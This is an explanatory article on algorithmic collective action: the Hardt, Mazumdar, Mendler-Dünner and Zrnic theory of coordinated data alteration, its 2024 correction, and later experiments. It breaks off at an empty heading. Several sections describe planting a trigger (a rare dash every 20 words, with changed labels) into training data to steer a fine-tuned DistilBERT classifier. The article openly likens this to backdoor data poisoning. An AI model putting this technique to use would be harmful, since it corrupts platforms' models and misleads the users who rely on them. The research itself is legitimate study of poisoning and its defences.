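# Algorithmic collective action in machine learning: the 2023 paper by Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, and later tests of it

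## The problem and the model

In algorithmic collective action, a group of users tries to change how a platform's learning algorithm behaves by coordinating changes to the data they give it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) gave the subject its first general mathematical theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

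Suppose freelancers look for work on a website where each of them uploads a resume. Software reads the text and tags it with skills such as "web developer" or "database administrator". Clients search by tag, so a freelancer whose resume is missing a tag loses jobs. The software's training data are the resumes that the site has already collected, together with their tags. Each training example has features, which the software reads (here the text), and a label, which it should learn to give (here the tag). The trained program, which takes features and returns a label, is called a classifier.

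If one freelancer rewrites a resume, only one example among tens of thousands changes, and training produces practically the same classifier as before. The freelancer can still copy phrases that the classifier seems to reward, but cannot change what it rewards. A few hundred freelancers who all make the same alteration might be able to change it. Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic study how many are needed.

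### The model step by step

The model has a firm, which runs the platform, and a population of individuals. Each individual corresponds to a single data point z = (x, y), with features x and label y. The base distribution, P0, describes how often each kind of data point occurs when nobody coordinates.

A fraction α of the population forms the collective. Its members agree on a strategy h, a rule that takes a data point and returns an altered one. The rule can only make changes that members are able and willing to make. For example, a freelancer can slip an unusual dash into a resume, or a video maker can add a watermark that viewers cannot see, without losing anything. Changing the label can be difficult or impossible, so the paper treats feature–label strategies, which alter both the input and its label, separately from feature-only strategies, which alter only the input.

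Write P* for the distribution that results when h acts on data points drawn from P0. The firm then observes the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P0.

A random data point from this mixture comes from the collective with probability α and from everyone else with probability 1 − α. The firm runs its learning algorithm on P and obtains a classifier f.

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 freelancers join a collective, so α is 0.005. Each member inserts the same rare symbol into their resume and changes its label to "software developer". If 20 in every 100,000 ordinary resumes already contain the symbol, the training data will have about 520 resumes with it. About 96 percent of those come from the collective, even though its members are only half a percent of the population. A classifier that fits its training data closely will connect the symbol with the label, which is why the paper's bounds on group size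 depend on how rare the symbol is.

The measure of success, S(α), depends on the goal. For planting a signal, the collective chooses a way g of marking an input and a target label y*, and success is

S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}, with x drawn from P0.

The collective's success is how often the classifier returns the chosen label when the mark is added to the input of a random person from the original population, who need not have belonged to the collective. The mark doesn't have to be artificial. In one of the paper's examples, members altruistically submit data resembling those of a vulnerable group, with a favorable label attached, so that the classifier learns to treat the group well.

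When the collective wants to erase a signal, g removes some information from the input, such as the length of a video, and success is the probability that f(x) = f(g(x)). A value of 1 means that the removed information never affects the output. The paper also covers firms that choose a model's numerical parameters by minimizing average error. In that case the collective aims for particular parameter values, and success is the negative of the distance between the firm's model and the target, so the best possible score is zero.

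The critical mass, α*, is the smallest collective size at which some available strategy reaches a chosen level of success. If the freelancers want 90 percent success, for instance, α* is the size of the smallest collective that could achieve it.

All of this concerns predictions, but freelancers presumably care more about income. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, links the two. Suppose a favorable prediction raises revenue by β on average and the mark itself doesn't affect revenue. A collective whose members use the mark then gains β times S(α) per member. If the classifier's output hardly affects who gets hired, β is close to zero, and even complete control over the classifier barely raises revenue.

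### What the model assumes

Each person supplies exactly one data point, so α is both a share of the people and a share of the data. This assumption suits resumes but is less suited to a streaming service, where a group of heavy listeners would hold a much larger share of the data than of the accounts.

The model also treats the members as a random sample of the population. P* comes from applying h to P0 itself, so members' data look like everyone else's before they alter anything. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calls this kind of condition neutrality, and considers it reasonable when, for example, people join because of attributes unrelated to their data and unknown to the platform. Many real groups would not meet this condition; a union of web developers would submit web developers' resumes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with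 Two Collectives* (2025) makes the related criticism that a collective's effect in the 2023 model depends only on its size, not on who its members are.

The model assumes that there is only one collective and that every member carries out the strategy as agreed. In practice, some people would misread the instructions, and a second group might pursue a different goal on the same platform. *Sync or Sink* (2025) relaxes both assumptions and derives guarantees for several groups whose members carry out their strategies imperfectly.

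The remaining assumptions concern the firm, and they favor the collective. The firm fits an optimal or nearly optimal classifier to the data. It does not look for suspicious patterns, throw out marked resumes or change its training procedure because it expects a campaign. In the basic theory it also knows the whole distribution P, whereas a real firm has only a finite sample. Finally, the firm must train on the members' data, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over that. If a firm bought a finished classifier and never retrained it, this kind of collective would have no training data to alter.

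### The authors and their setting

In 2023 Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Eric Mazumdar was at the California Institute of Technology, and Tijana Zrnic was at the University of California, Berkeley. Hardt had previously been a professor at Berkeley, Mendler-Dünner had been a postdoctoral fellow there, and Mazumdar had received a doctorate there in 2021. Hardt was also one of Zrnic's two doctoral advisers, according to MIT's profile of Zrnic.

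Hardt had moved to Tübingen to found the Social Foundations of Computation department. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' 2021 announcement, *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, Hardt complained that computer science "had neglected society" and described the aim of extending the discipline into a social science. Mendler-Dünner joined as a group leader. With Meena Jagadeesan, the two then defined "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can shift its participants' behavior by changing its algorithm. The department's page *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* introduces collective action as the reverse question of how participants can organize to exercise power over the platform.

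### Where the idea came from

Research on gig work, short-term jobs that people find through platforms, motivated the model. Hardt and colleagues cite field studies of freelancers who cooperated in choosing what data to give the platform Upwork, and of ride-hailing drivers who used bots or several phone apps. These studies show that workers try to influence algorithms together. The model is meant to calculate how many workers a given effort needs.

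Computer scientists had already tried to measure the effect of a simpler tactic, the data strike, in which users withhold or delete their data, often while continuing to use the service. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes on one million film ratings by 6,040 people. They removed strikers' ratings from the training data and gave strikers recommendations based only on each film's average rating. When 30 percent of users went on strike, the system lost about half of the benefit of personalized recommendations. With twenty times as many ratings, the same share of strikers removed 37 percent of the benefit. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, and users who stayed lost only about 4 percent.

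Withholding data therefore has little effect on a large platform unless many people take part, because the remaining data contain the same patterns. By contrast, the 500 freelancers in the example above alter their data to add a pattern that hardly exists elsewhere, so other people's resumes do little to dilute it. The two tactics are only partly comparable, because a strike aims to make the whole service worse, while a planted signal affects only inputs that carry it. The strike simulations also bear on the assumption that the collective is random. When half of the women in the data went on strike, recommendations worsened about four times as much for the women who did not strike as for the remaining users, though both declines were below half a percent.

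In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) defined data leverage as the power that people derive from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data. Besides striking, a group can use this power by contributing misleading data or by giving its data to a competitor. They noted that if the company can detect and delete the misleading data, the campaign shrinks to a data strike. For a collective of half a percent, that strike would be too small to matter, so much depends on the assumption that the firm is passive. Hardt and colleagues present their model as a theoretical framework for judging how effective such strategies can be.

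The other main source is strategic classification, a theory that Hardt helped create and that the 2023 paper reverses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who sees it and may then change his features at some cost. Its example is a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. The Jury therefore has to choose a rule that will still classify people correctly after they have responded in their own interest. In this theory, the firm moves first and anticipates the responses, and each individual reacts alone.

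Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues had already questioned that order in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021). They argued that it depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past that filter. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers revise their emails once a week, the spammers have to predict how the filter will respond, so they in effect move first. Drivers do the same when they log off together so that the pricing algorithm reacts to the shortage, and come back when fares have risen. Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides can prefer this reversed order when the classifier is a logistic regression, a standard type.

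The 2023 paper keeps users as the leaders but replaces individuals acting separately with a coordinated group. Its firm is passive because a platform that constantly retrains on whatever data arrive is the follower in the game, and it optimizes predictably enough for a collective to plan around.

### The resemblance to data poisoning

Planting a signal is very similar in technique to a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning in which an attacker inserts harmful examples into training data to teach a model to react to a hidden trigger. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They cite a proof by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of altered examples can be enough for an attack if the model has sufficient capacity to memorize. They also cite image recognition experiments by Cinà and others, in which success rose with the number of altered examples along curves similar to those Hardt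 and colleagues found.

They nevertheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They argue that the manipulation arises because the firm and its users want different things, and that users who share data and coordinate are legitimately pursuing their own interests. They add that research on poisoning has concentrated on making models perform worse, and that few papers have questioned the field's habit of taking the institution's side. A collective of freelancers doesn't need to damage the classifier, and may be content for the site to work as before on every resume without the mark.

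The mathematics does not depend on this argument about purposes, and the same formulas apply to a ring of spammers. A well-meaning collective can also do harm. For example, if the classifier learns to rate marked resumes as highly qualified, freelancers without the mark may drop down the list and clients may hire the wrong person. Vincent and colleagues were warier in *Data Leverage*, where they described poisoning as inherently deceptive, warned that it can spoil a service for other users, and noted that laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply. In their view, whether a campaign counts as dissent or sabotage would depend on the society and the details of the case.

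## What the theorems prove

Each theorem in the 2023 paper gives a collective size at which one particular strategy is guaranteed to reach a chosen level of success. The critical mass, α*, can't be larger than that size, but it may well be smaller, because another strategy could work better or the proven size could be larger than the strategy needs. No theorem in the paper shows that a collective below some size must fail.

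The formulas below follow the version of August 2024, in which Hardt and colleagues corrected an error in the conference paper.

### Planting a signal when members can change labels

Under the feature–label strategy, every member adds the mark to their input and changes their label to the target label, so h(x, y) = (g(x), y*). The result depends on the collective's size and three other quantities.

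The uniqueness, ξ, is an upper bound on the share of the base distribution that already carries the mark. The gap, Δ, measures how strongly ordinary data with the mark point to some other label:

Δ = max over x in the signal set of [max over y of P0(y|x) − P0(y*|x)].

Here P0(y|x) is the probability of label y among ordinary data points with input x. If 70 percent of the ordinary resumes with a marked text have the label "web developer" and 20 percent have the target label, "software developer", the gap for that text is 0.5. Δ is the largest gap in the signal set. It is 0 if the target label is already the most common one for every marked input, and it cannot exceed 1.

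The suboptimality, ε, allows for a classifier that doesn't fit its data perfectly. A perfect classifier (ε = 0) returns the most common label for each input. With a positive ε, the classifier may act as though up to a share ε of the data points at each input had been replaced. If the labels at an input split 60 to 40, an ε of 0.2 can change which label the classifier returns, but an ε of 0.05 is too small to do so.

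For ε below one half, the theorem states that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The proof is easiest to follow with ε = 0. Take one marked input x. All the data points that the collective has placed there have the target label, and they make up a share αP*(x) of the training data. Among everyone else's data points at x, the leading rival label is ahead of the target by at most (1 − α)P0(x)Δ. The classifier returns the target label if the collective's share is larger than that lead:

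αP*(x) > (1 − α)P0(x)Δ.

So, like the 500 freelancers in the earlier example, the collective has to outnumber only the few people who already have the mark.

The rest of the proof limits how often the collective can lose this contest. It loses only at marked inputs where ordinary data points are numerous compared with its own, and marked points make up at most a share ξ of the ordinary data. The collective therefore loses at no more than a share ((1 − α)/α)ξΔ of the marked inputs, which is the amount the formula subtracts from 1. This step also assumes that members are a random sample, since their marked inputs must resemble those on which success is measured.

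Suppose that one ordinary resume in 10,000 carries the mark (ξ = 0.0001), that these resumes never have the target label and always share one other label (Δ = 1), and that the classifier is perfect. Rearranging the formula for a success level s gives

α* ≤ ξΔ/(1 − s + ξΔ).

For 90 percent success, this is 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.1 percent, so 25 people would be enough in a training set of 25,000 resumes. On average, 2.5 ordinary resumes in that set would also carry the mark. These ordinary resumes could match the collective's 25 on at most a tenth of the marked inputs, which is the failure rate the collective has accepted.

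If the mark is ten times rarer, the collective can be roughly one tenth the size. If the mark never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the formula predicts complete success for a collective of any size, even one person. This follows because the theorem assumes the firm knows the whole distribution. A real classifier would probably need more than one example.

### Planting a signal when members can only change the input

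Under the feature-only strategy, members who already have the target label add the mark to their data, and all other members leave theirs unchanged. If the target label is "software developer", a member labeled "database administrator" changes nothing.

The bound now needs a constant p, the least probability of the target label for any input. In symbols, P0(y*|x) ≥ p for every x. With a perfect classifier,

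S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ.

With p = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, 90 percent success needs a collective of at most 0.9 percent, or 225 people out of 25,000. If a tenth of those members have the target label, 22 or 23 of them mark their resumes, which is close to the 25 in the earlier example. The bound on the collective's size is nine times as large because most members can't contribute.

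Since p is a minimum over all inputs, a single unusual resume can make the bound useless. A resume describing twenty years of database work might have one chance in a thousand of being labeled "web developer". With p = 0.001, the bound on the critical mass rises to 99.9 percent of the population. Hardt and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to, say, the 99 percent of the population for whom p is larger, and accepting a slightly lower guaranteed success.

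Imperfect training also raises the required size more for the feature-only strategy. *Sync or Sink* gives the corrected formula for positive ε. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the required size rises from 0.9 percent to about 2 percent, whereas for the feature–label strategy it rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Once ε/(1 − ε) reaches p, the feature-only formula gives no guarantee.

### Erasing a signal

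To erase a signal, members keep their inputs and change their labels. Each member adopts the label that would be most likely if the unwanted information were missing:

h(x, y) = (x, the label y that maximizes P0(y|g(x))).

For example, if video makers want a platform to ignore length, each of them gives a video the label that people would typically give to videos that match it in everything but length. The members have to pool their data to estimate that label, and a larger collective will estimate it better.

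The difficulty depends on how much the erased information reveals about the label. The paper measures this by

τ = the average over x of [max over y of |P0(y|x) − P0(y|g(x))|].

If knowing a video's length never changes the probability of any label, τ is zero. With a perfect classifier, the theorem gives

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ.

Even when the erased information shifts the probability of a label by at most one percentage point on average (τ = 0.01), the bound on the critical mass for 90 percent success is about 17 percent, or more than 4,000 people out of 25,000.

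The collective has to be so large because it now competes with everyone else's data on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a certain kind of video has a slightly better than even chance of being labeled "good" if its length is unknown, but only a 40 percent chance once its length is known. The label "bad" then leads by 20 points among non-members, and the collective overturns that lead only if α is greater than 0.2(1 − α), so it needs more than about 17 percent of the population. If a tenth of all videos are like this one and the labels of the rest don't depend on length, the average τ is only about 0.01, and the bound has to cover that case.

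When ε is positive, the proof requires a larger collective. At each input x, α must exceed 2(1 − α)τ(x) + ε/(1 − ε), where τ(x) is the sensitivity at that input. With ε = 0.05, a collective smaller than about 5 percent has no guarantee, however little the erased information matters.

### Steering the model's parameters

Two more theorems cover firms that minimize average error, or loss. Here θ stands for the model's parameters and θ* for the collective's target.

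The gradient of the average loss on data distribution P, written g_P(θ), points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and its length, ‖g_P(θ)‖, measures how steep the growth is. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, any point with a zero gradient is a minimum, so a collective that makes this gradient zero at θ* makes θ* an optimal choice for the firm.

The gradient-neutralizing strategy does this directly. Members look for replacement data, with distribution P', whose gradient at θ* points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the base distribution. The two cancel when α‖g_P'(θ*)‖ = (1 − α)‖g_P0(θ*)‖, and so

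α* ≤ ‖g_P0(θ*)‖/(‖g_P'(θ*)‖ + ‖g_P0(θ*)‖).

If the collective is larger than necessary, only some of its members submit replacement data, so that the model does not overshoot.

Suppose a firm predicts the same score for everyone and minimizes half the squared error, so it chooses the average. The average is 50, and a collective wants the firm to choose 51. At 51 the base gradient has length 1. Members who report a score of 100 produce a gradient of length 49 in the opposite direction, so a collective of 1/(49 + 1), or 2 percent of the population, is enough. If members can't plausibly report more than 60, the opposing gradient has length 9 and the collective must be 10 percent. The critical mass thus depends on how far the target is from what the firm would otherwise choose and on how extreme the members' data can be, so a firm raises it by clipping unusual values.

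Hardt and colleagues show how to construct suitable replacement data for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The features in this data point in the opposite direction to the base gradient, so the change could be much more conspicuous than adding a dash to a resume.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so a zero gradient at θ* no longer means that training will end there. The gradient-control strategy instead steers the training step by step. At each step the firm computes the average gradient at its current parameters θ and moves a short distance η against it. The collective sees θ and chooses data with the gradient

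g_P'(θ) = −((1 − α)/α) · g_P0(θ) + k(θ − θ*),

where k is a positive number below 1/(αη). The first term cancels everyone else's influence. The remaining term pulls the model toward the target, so that each step multiplies the distance to θ* by 1 − ηαk. If that factor is 0.99, about 37 percent of the distance remains after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500.

This would give a collective control over practically any model, but the conditions are strict. Members must see the model and change their data at every step. Federated learning, in which many devices repeatedly send updates to a shared model, allows this, but a site that collects resumes once and trains in private does not. Members must also cancel the base gradient along the straight line from the original model to the target. A collective of 1 percent would have to supply data with a gradient 99 times as large as that of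 the base distribution, plus whatever is needed to move the model. This is feasible only if the base gradients along that line are small.

### The correction of 2024

Etienne Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, found a mistake in how the paper treated imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues thank him in the revised version. The mistake affected the results on planting and erasing for positive ε. The results for ε = 0 and the theorems on parameters did not change.

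In the conference paper, Hardt and colleagues had given the feature–label bound as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ − ε/(1 − ε).

In the original formula, an imperfect classifier reduces the collective's success by a fixed amount, about 5 percentage points when ε is 0.05. In the corrected formula, ε multiplies the term that contains ξ, so the effect of ε disappears as the mark becomes rarer.

The definition of ε changed as well. Originally, ε limited how far the classifier could depart from the best classifier over the whole training distribution. The old bound couldn't hold under that definition. Suppose the collective is 0.1 percent of the population and ε is 0.05. The firm may then misjudge 5 percent of all its data, which is far more than all the marked resumes, so it can ignore the mark completely. Success would be zero, while the old formula gives about 85 percent with ξ = 0.0001 and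 Δ = 1. The proof compared ε/(1 − ε) with the tiny share of the training data at a single input, then carried the same term into the final bound as if averaging over inputs didn't change it.

The revised version limits the departure at each input separately. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, call this "conditional suboptimality" to distinguish it from the original definition. An ε of 0.05 means something different in each version, so readers can't compare the two bounds directly. The corrected theorem also assumes more about the firm, because a classifier that is right about nearly all resumes but wrong about the rare marked ones could have a small ε under the old definition and a large one under the new.

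A smaller problem appears to remain. Both versions measure the departure by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, but the proof covers only the replacement of a share ε of the data without regard to labels. Label splits of 60–40 and 45–55 are only 0.15 apart in total variation, yet the paper's lemma implies that a departure of 0.15 can't reverse a 60–40 split. Allowing for such cases changes the last factor in the feature–label bound to (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε). With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the factor rises from 1.11 to 1.22, so the practical difference is slight.

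### Bounds that a collective can compute

Gauthier and colleagues also object on more practical grounds that a collective deciding whether to act doesn't know Δ, p or τ, and that some of the strategies require population statistics its members don't have. Altering data can be risky for members, so they would want some assurance beforehand.

They address this by estimating everything from the members' own data. In their model, a platform trains on N people, n of whom belong to the collective. The members know N, pool their original records and calculate a lower bound on success that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. They subtract a margin of error from each estimate. These margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of members matters as well as their share of the population.

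The resulting curve rises in steps because each marked input has its own threshold, which depends on how often the input appears in the collective's altered data and how far a rival label leads the target label for that input. When the collective grows past a threshold, the classifier's output for that input flips and success jumps. The 2023 bound replaces these separate thresholds with a worst case for the whole signal set. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, for a perfect classifier and unlimited data, their feature–label bound is at least as good as the 2023 bound.

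They tested the method on an artificial dataset of 3 million cars, each rated "Excellent", "Good", "Average" or "Poor". The imaginary collective campaigned against a type of diesel SUV. Its members changed every feature of their records except the country of manufacture to match that type, which left five possible marked inputs. With a million people in the training data, the computed bound implied that a collective needed about 10 percent of them to have a significant influence. In the simulation, just under 5 percent was enough for every target label except "Excellent", which the collective did not need to plant because it was already the most common rating for all five inputs.

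These percentages are much higher than in the resume example because the mark was not rare, with almost 7 percent of the cars already in the signal set. Putting the published label counts for "Poor" into the 2023 formula gives a critical mass of up to 29 percent for 90 percent success. The new bound is considerably better even after its deductions for sampling error, though those deductions are still large. In three of the five countries, SUVs of this type rated "Excellent" outnumbered those rated "Poor" by about 0.6 percent of all cars. For a collective of 100,000, a single margin of error is also about 0.6 percentage points, and the bound subtracts several such margins.

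The collective's prospects were far worse when members could change only the features. Gauthier and colleagues had improved the strategy by having members without the target label move their data out of the signal set, so that it did not work against the campaign. Planting "Average" or "Poor" still seemed to require a majority of the population. In four of the five countries, no car of the targeted type was rated "Average", so p was zero and the 2023 theorem would have given no guarantee.

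The paper adds a goal called unplanting, in which the collective wants the classifier to return anything except a certain label. For each marked input, it is better for members to plant the most likely alternative label than to plant the same one everywhere, because the most likely alternative needs the smallest increase to overtake the unwanted label. In the car simulation, 2,000 members' records were enough to choose the alternatives well. The bound for removing "Excellent" was again about 10 percent, but about 3 percent was enough in practice.

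Erasing a signal remains difficult because the bound depends on the frequency of every possible input, and the car data allow about 2.4 billion combinations of features. Gauthier and colleagues expect the bound to be impractical in most cases, and they did not simulate erasing.

They also argue that large platforms may be more vulnerable, because the same percentage of users supplies more data for the estimates. The planting strategy requires no estimates, though, so extra data improve the members' forecast of its effect but not the effect itself. For unplanting and erasing, better estimates can improve both the forecast and the strategy.

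The forecasts are also less accurate if members are not a random sample. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled records of people who oppose SUVs would probably contain fewer SUVs than a random sample would. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* extends computable bounds to platforms where several groups act at once and each has only partial knowledge of the others.

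## Controlled experiments on classifiers

### The resume experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested planting a signal, one of the goals in their theory. They used 29,783 resumes from a large freelancing platform, 25,000 for training and 4,783 for testing. Each resume has up to ten tags for software and IT skills.

The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general English text. Hardt and colleagues fine-tuned it by training it further on the resumes for five epochs, or passes through the dataset. It then got about 97 percent of individual tag decisions right. They did more than 2,000 training runs, varying the size of the collective and the target tag.

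The mark was a small dash inserted after every 20 words. No ordinary resume in the data contains this dash. To measure success, Hardt and colleagues inserted the dash in every test resume. They counted how often the model included the target tag among its predictions, and how often it ranked that tag first.

When members changed both their text and their label, the collective consistently controlled both outcomes with well below 0.5 percent of the data, or fewer than 125 resumes. The paper's introduction gives the number as "fewer than one hundred", which is less than 0.4 percent of the training set. Both figures are rounded from a curve, so neither is an exact threshold.

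When members could change only their text, the dash went into resumes that already had the target tag. Marking about 10 percent of those resumes was enough to make the model add the tag reliably to marked test resumes. The number of altered resumes therefore depends on how common the tag is:

| Target tag | Share of all resumes | 10% of training resumes with the tag | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
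| Database administrator | 11% | about 275 | about 1% |
| Web developer | 23% | about 575 | about 2% |
| Software developer | 50% | about 1,250 | about 5% |

The introduction's "a few hundred resumes" fits database administrators and roughly fits web developers, but is too low for software developers. These are also counts of altered resumes, not of members. Since members without the target tag do nothing, a randomly drawn collective needs 10 percent of the whole population, or 2,500 people, to alter 10 percent of the resumes that have a given tag. Organizers could avoid idle members by recruiting only people who have the tag, but the collective would no longer be the random sample the theorem assumes.

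The text-only strategy did not reliably control the model's top prediction. A marked resume gained the tag "database administrator", but the model might still rank another skill higher. If clients filter by tag, the extra tag could be enough for a freelancer. The top prediction is a better test of the theory, though, because the theorems describe a classifier that returns a single label.

### Three checks against the theory

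The dash never occurs in ordinary resumes, so ξ is zero, and according to the theorem even one person should then succeed completely. The real model needed many more examples, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's numbers. Hardt and colleagues instead changed one condition at a time and checked whether success rose or fell as the theory predicts.

Hardt and colleagues suspected that the text-only strategy failed to control the top prediction because p, the target label's minimum probability, was too small. To raise p, they gave random labels to a share of the training data, up to about 30 percent, and repeated the test with "web developer" as the target. Even a small share of random labels greatly improved control of the top prediction. This agrees with the corrected formula, which gives a guarantee only if p is greater than ε/(1 − ε). Random labels help diagnose the failure, but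 freelancers would not want to use them as a tactic because they also make the classifier worse for everyone.

The next experiment varied training length from one to five epochs. Both strategies worked better after longer training, which Hardt and colleagues connect with the suboptimality, ε. Since the 2024 correction, this connection is weaker than they suggest. When ξ is zero, the feature–label formula guarantees full success for every ε below one half, so it can't explain a gradual improvement. More likely, the model had hardly learned from the marked resumes after one epoch, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

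Varying the spacing of the dash from every 10 words to every 50 made little difference. The theory predicts this because success depends on how rare marked texts are among ordinary resumes. If no ordinary resume contains the dash, five dashes make a text as distinctive as fifty do.

Hardt and colleagues did not test erasing or either of the gradient strategies. They worked offline with a fixed dataset, and their simulated firm did nothing to defend itself. A real firm that looked for unusual characters could probably find and delete a dash that recurs every 20 words.

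### Changing how the firm trains

The theory describes the firm's classifier only by how close it comes to the best possible one. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) examined whether the training method also matters. They studied distributionally robust optimization, which firms can use to reduce a model's error on the group it serves worst. They also studied stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which tends to find simple patterns first.

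In the experiments, a collective's success, and even its effective size, depended strongly on the learning algorithm. With training methods designed for fairness, a larger collective did not always have more influence, according to a summary on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning* page. A plausible reason is that these methods give extra weight to data that the model gets wrong. A small collective with unusual data could receive this extra weight, then lose some of it once the collective is large enough for the model to fit its data well. The critical mass is a useful threshold only if success keeps rising with size, so it is a less reliable guide for planning a campaign against a firm that uses these methods.

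Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied firms that train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result. Take two datasets, d and d', that differ in one record. A training procedure M has a privacy budget of b if, for every set of possible outcomes S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^b · Pr[M(d') ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. For a group of k people the budget grows to k times b, so the definition promises very little about the influence of a hundred people acting together.

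The training method firms use to achieve this privacy can still hinder a collective. At each training step, the firm shortens the gradient of any record that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The shortening limits how much each marked record can change the model, and the noise can hide the remaining effect of a small group.

Solanki and colleagues repeated the resume experiment with the same dash and the same model. They also planted visual patterns in two image collections and altered one column of a bank's marketing records. In each case, members also changed the labels on their data. On all four datasets, stronger privacy meant that the collective had to be larger to achieve nearly perfect success.

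Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms can't rely on privacy to block collectives without making their models uncompetitive. Their accuracy figures support this for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy fell from 86 percent without privacy to 61 percent with a privacy budget of 15 and 44 percent with a budget of 1. But for handwritten digits it fell only from 100 to 95 percent at the strictest setting, and for the bank records from 82 to 80 percent. On the resumes, private training reduced accuracy from 96 to 86 percent, but tightening the budget from 15 to 1 did not reduce it further. A firm already training privately on this data could therefore have made collective action harder without losing any more measured accuracy. They found no specific evidence that firms use privacy for this purpose.

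Their theorem concerns the gradient-control strategy. They did not test this strategy because identifying one target set of parameters for a large neural network is infeasible, so the experiments test planting instead.

### Competing groups and careless members

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, two groups inserted characters into the same resume data at the same time. Each group also changed its members' labels to try to make its own target tag rank first. A group acting alone could reach nearly 100 percent success, but success could fall to nearly 25 percent when a second group was present.

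Two groups that use the same character for different tags inevitably interfere with each other. The classifier can rank only one of those tags first on any marked resume, so the groups' success rates cannot add up to more than 100 percent. The researchers also found a conflict that neither group could easily have foreseen. They gave the groups different target tags and two different characters, neither of which occurred in the original resumes. Both groups still did worse, because the tokenizer, which converts text into units the model can process, treated the two characters as identical.

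A different pair of characters, found in fewer than 30 of the 25,000 data points, caused no such conflict. With enough participants, both groups achieved almost full success, and at low participation the second group's presence could even help. Following the theory and picking the rarest possible mark can therefore be a mistake if the mark is so rare that the software has no separate representation for it. Members could check this in advance if they knew which tokenizer the firm used.

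Groups with the same target tag but different characters did not noticeably harm each other. When the tokenizer did not distinguish between the groups' characters, success depended on relative size, and one group needed nearly twice as many participants as its rival to succeed. Adding a third group helped whichever of the first two shared its target and weakened the other.

Mistakes inside a single collective can have a similar effect. *Sync or Sink* used the resumes again, with 20,000 for training. Members were supposed to insert an opening brace every 20 words, but in simulated misunderstandings some used a wrong character, some put the brace in random places, and some did both. In one version, members who made a mistake also submitted a random label.

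With a collective of 0.5 percent, or about 100 people, success fell from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent as more members used both a wrong character and a wrong label. A wrong character did much less damage when the label was correct. Putting the right character in the wrong place did less harm than using the wrong character, which fits the earlier finding that spacing hardly matters.

A collective of 0.25 percent in which 10 percent of members made mistakes did better than one of 0.5 percent in which 40 percent made mistakes. About 45 members followed the instructions in the smaller group and about 60 in the larger one, so the larger group's faulty resumes must have reduced its success. The model had probably learned in part that any odd character repeated through a resume signaled the target tag, and the mislabeled resumes taught it the opposite. Organizers may therefore gain more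 from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more people.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues extended the theory to any number of groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025). Their bound on a group's success falls as other groups' data carry its mark more often, and as more people belong to groups with different target labels. They illustrated the bound with neighborhood associations that try to influence a city's climate planning software.

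The 2026 successor, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, includes tests and also calculates the average success that its bound could guarantee. For four groups that shared a mark and together made up 40 percent of the data, the average was 0.97 when the groups were similar in size and chose the same label, and close to zero when they chose different labels. Groups whose marks do not overlap neither help nor hinder one another, so each has only the influence of its own members.

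They also trained classifiers on data altered by two groups that together made up 30 percent of the population. One dataset was synthetic and the other came from US Census records, with 30 cases in each. Decision-tree models always gave the groups at least the guaranteed success. Logistic regression fell short in two of the synthetic cases, where it was too simple to fit the data and so did not meet the theorem's assumption. In eight of the synthetic cases and nine of the Census cases, the guarantee was so weak that no classifier could have violated it. These tests support the bounds for large groups, but not the claim that a fraction of a percent is enough.

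### Relabeling for fairness

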